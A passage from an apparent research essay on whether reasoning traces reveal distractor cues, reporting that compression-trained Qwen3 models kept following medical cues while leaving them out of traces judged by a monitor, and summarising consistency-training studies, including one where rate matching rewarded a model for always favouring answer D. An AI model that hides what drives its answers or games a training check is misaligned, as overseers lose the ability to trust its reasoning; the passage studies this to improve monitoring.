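Training can also make a model stop mentioning cues without penalizing the mentions. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with L1 at the smallest budget, the medical cues kept their influence, as the table above shows. But among responses that gave the cued answer, the share whose trace ignored the cue, as judged by a monitoring model, rose from 6% to 40%. In one example, the original model picks the wrong drug, citing the doctors' usual choice, while the trained model makes a clinical case for the same drug and leaves the cue out. For Qwen3-4B, the share of responses that mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with the model's own medical argument rose from 11% to 37%.

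This happened mainly under heavy compression, and most of the trained models remained nearly as easy to monitor as before. Still, it shows that fewer mentions of a cue don't prove that the cue has less influence. Cues that affect models without being mentioned had already suggested this.

A small pilot experiment tested whether a word still influences reasoning traces that avoid it. gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super were told to answer 150 questions without using a word central to each question, such as "moles" in a chemistry problem. Nemotron never succeeded, and gpt-oss-120b kept the word and its synonyms out of only 14 traces. According to a separate model that measures similarity in meaning, those 14 traces still came close to the forbidden concept at some point.

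That is weak evidence of hidden influence. Any good answer to a question about moles will be close in meaning to the word. The analysis also compared the closest sentence in each trace with an average for sentences that didn't contain the word, and the closest of many sentences will look close even by chance. The experiment used an instruction instead of training, and the words it used were needed to answer the question, unlike distractors. At most, it shows that searching for a word can miss the topic.

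### Rewarding the same answer with and without the distractor

A developer who wants to reduce reliance can build the test for it into the reward. With $x_d$ again for the prompt with the distractor and $x$ for the prompt without it, a suitable reward would be

$$R = C - w_G\,\bigl|\,p(\text{wrong} \mid x_d) - p(\text{wrong} \mid x)\,\bigr|$$

The model in the earlier example gave wrong answers 20% of the time with the riddle and 1% without it, so its gap is 0.19. This reward doesn't depend on whether the traces mention the riddle. A model therefore isn't penalized for repeating the riddle and dismissing it, and it gets no extra reward for using it without mentioning it.

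Researchers already train models in a similar way, mostly against misleading cues. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue. In the simplest version, the model first answers the prompt without the cue, and that answer becomes the training target for the version with the cue.

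*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four methods on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One method matches the output text, and two match the model's internal activations or its attention. The fourth, rate matching, is the closest to the formula above. It uses reinforcement learning to train the model to choose the cued option about as often with the cue as without it.

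The training cue was a suggested answer placed before the question. All four methods reduced its influence. On Gemma, text matching and rate matching removed at least three quarters of that influence, and the other two methods removed about half. On Llama, rate matching removed nearly all of it. Accuracy on questions without a cue fell by at most five percentage points.

The effect was weaker for five kinds of cue that the training hadn't included. One is a "distractor fact", which *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) defines as an irrelevant fact about one of the wrong options. Of the cues in these tests, it is the most similar to the 61%, although it still draws attention to a particular answer.

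Training also made the models less likely to follow correct cues. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, then added a cue for either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount. The models had learned to give cues less weight, but not to judge whether they were correct. When the researchers made the text-matching targets depend on whether the cue was correct, the training mostly just became less effective.

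This is less of a drawback for a true distractor, because the model should always leave it out of its answer. But whether something is a distractor depends on the question. The 61% is irrelevant if the user asks how many fruits there are, but essential if the user asks how likely it is that both varieties are the ones in the riddle. Training on the first question alone could teach a model to ignore probabilities. A better training set would include both questions, so that changing the percentage should change the answer to the second but not the first.

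The training cues always came before the answer options, and training also had less effect on cues that came after them. Among cues that were about equally strong before training, activation matching on Llama removed 82% of the influence of cues before the options and 17% of the influence of cues after them. Rate matching on Llama depended much less on position. Position dependence matters for self-priming because restating a distractor moves it closer to the answer.

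Closing the gap can also reward a model for favoring one answer letter. After rate matching, Gemma answered D on 54% of the questions without a cue. A model that prefers D whatever the prompt contains will look resistant to any cue for A, B or C. The correctness term in the formula is meant to penalize such shortcuts.

Gupta and colleagues asked their models to answer immediately with a letter, so the models wrote no trace. With a reasoning model, the choice of method would affect the trace as well as the answer. Matching the output text would train the model to reproduce a trace it wrote without seeing the riddle, which would never mention the riddle. The model would then mention the riddle less often even if it still relied on it just as much, and the mention penalty has the same problem. Matching only the answers would leave the model free to write about the riddle, so a developer could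 check whether the restatements disappear along with the errors.
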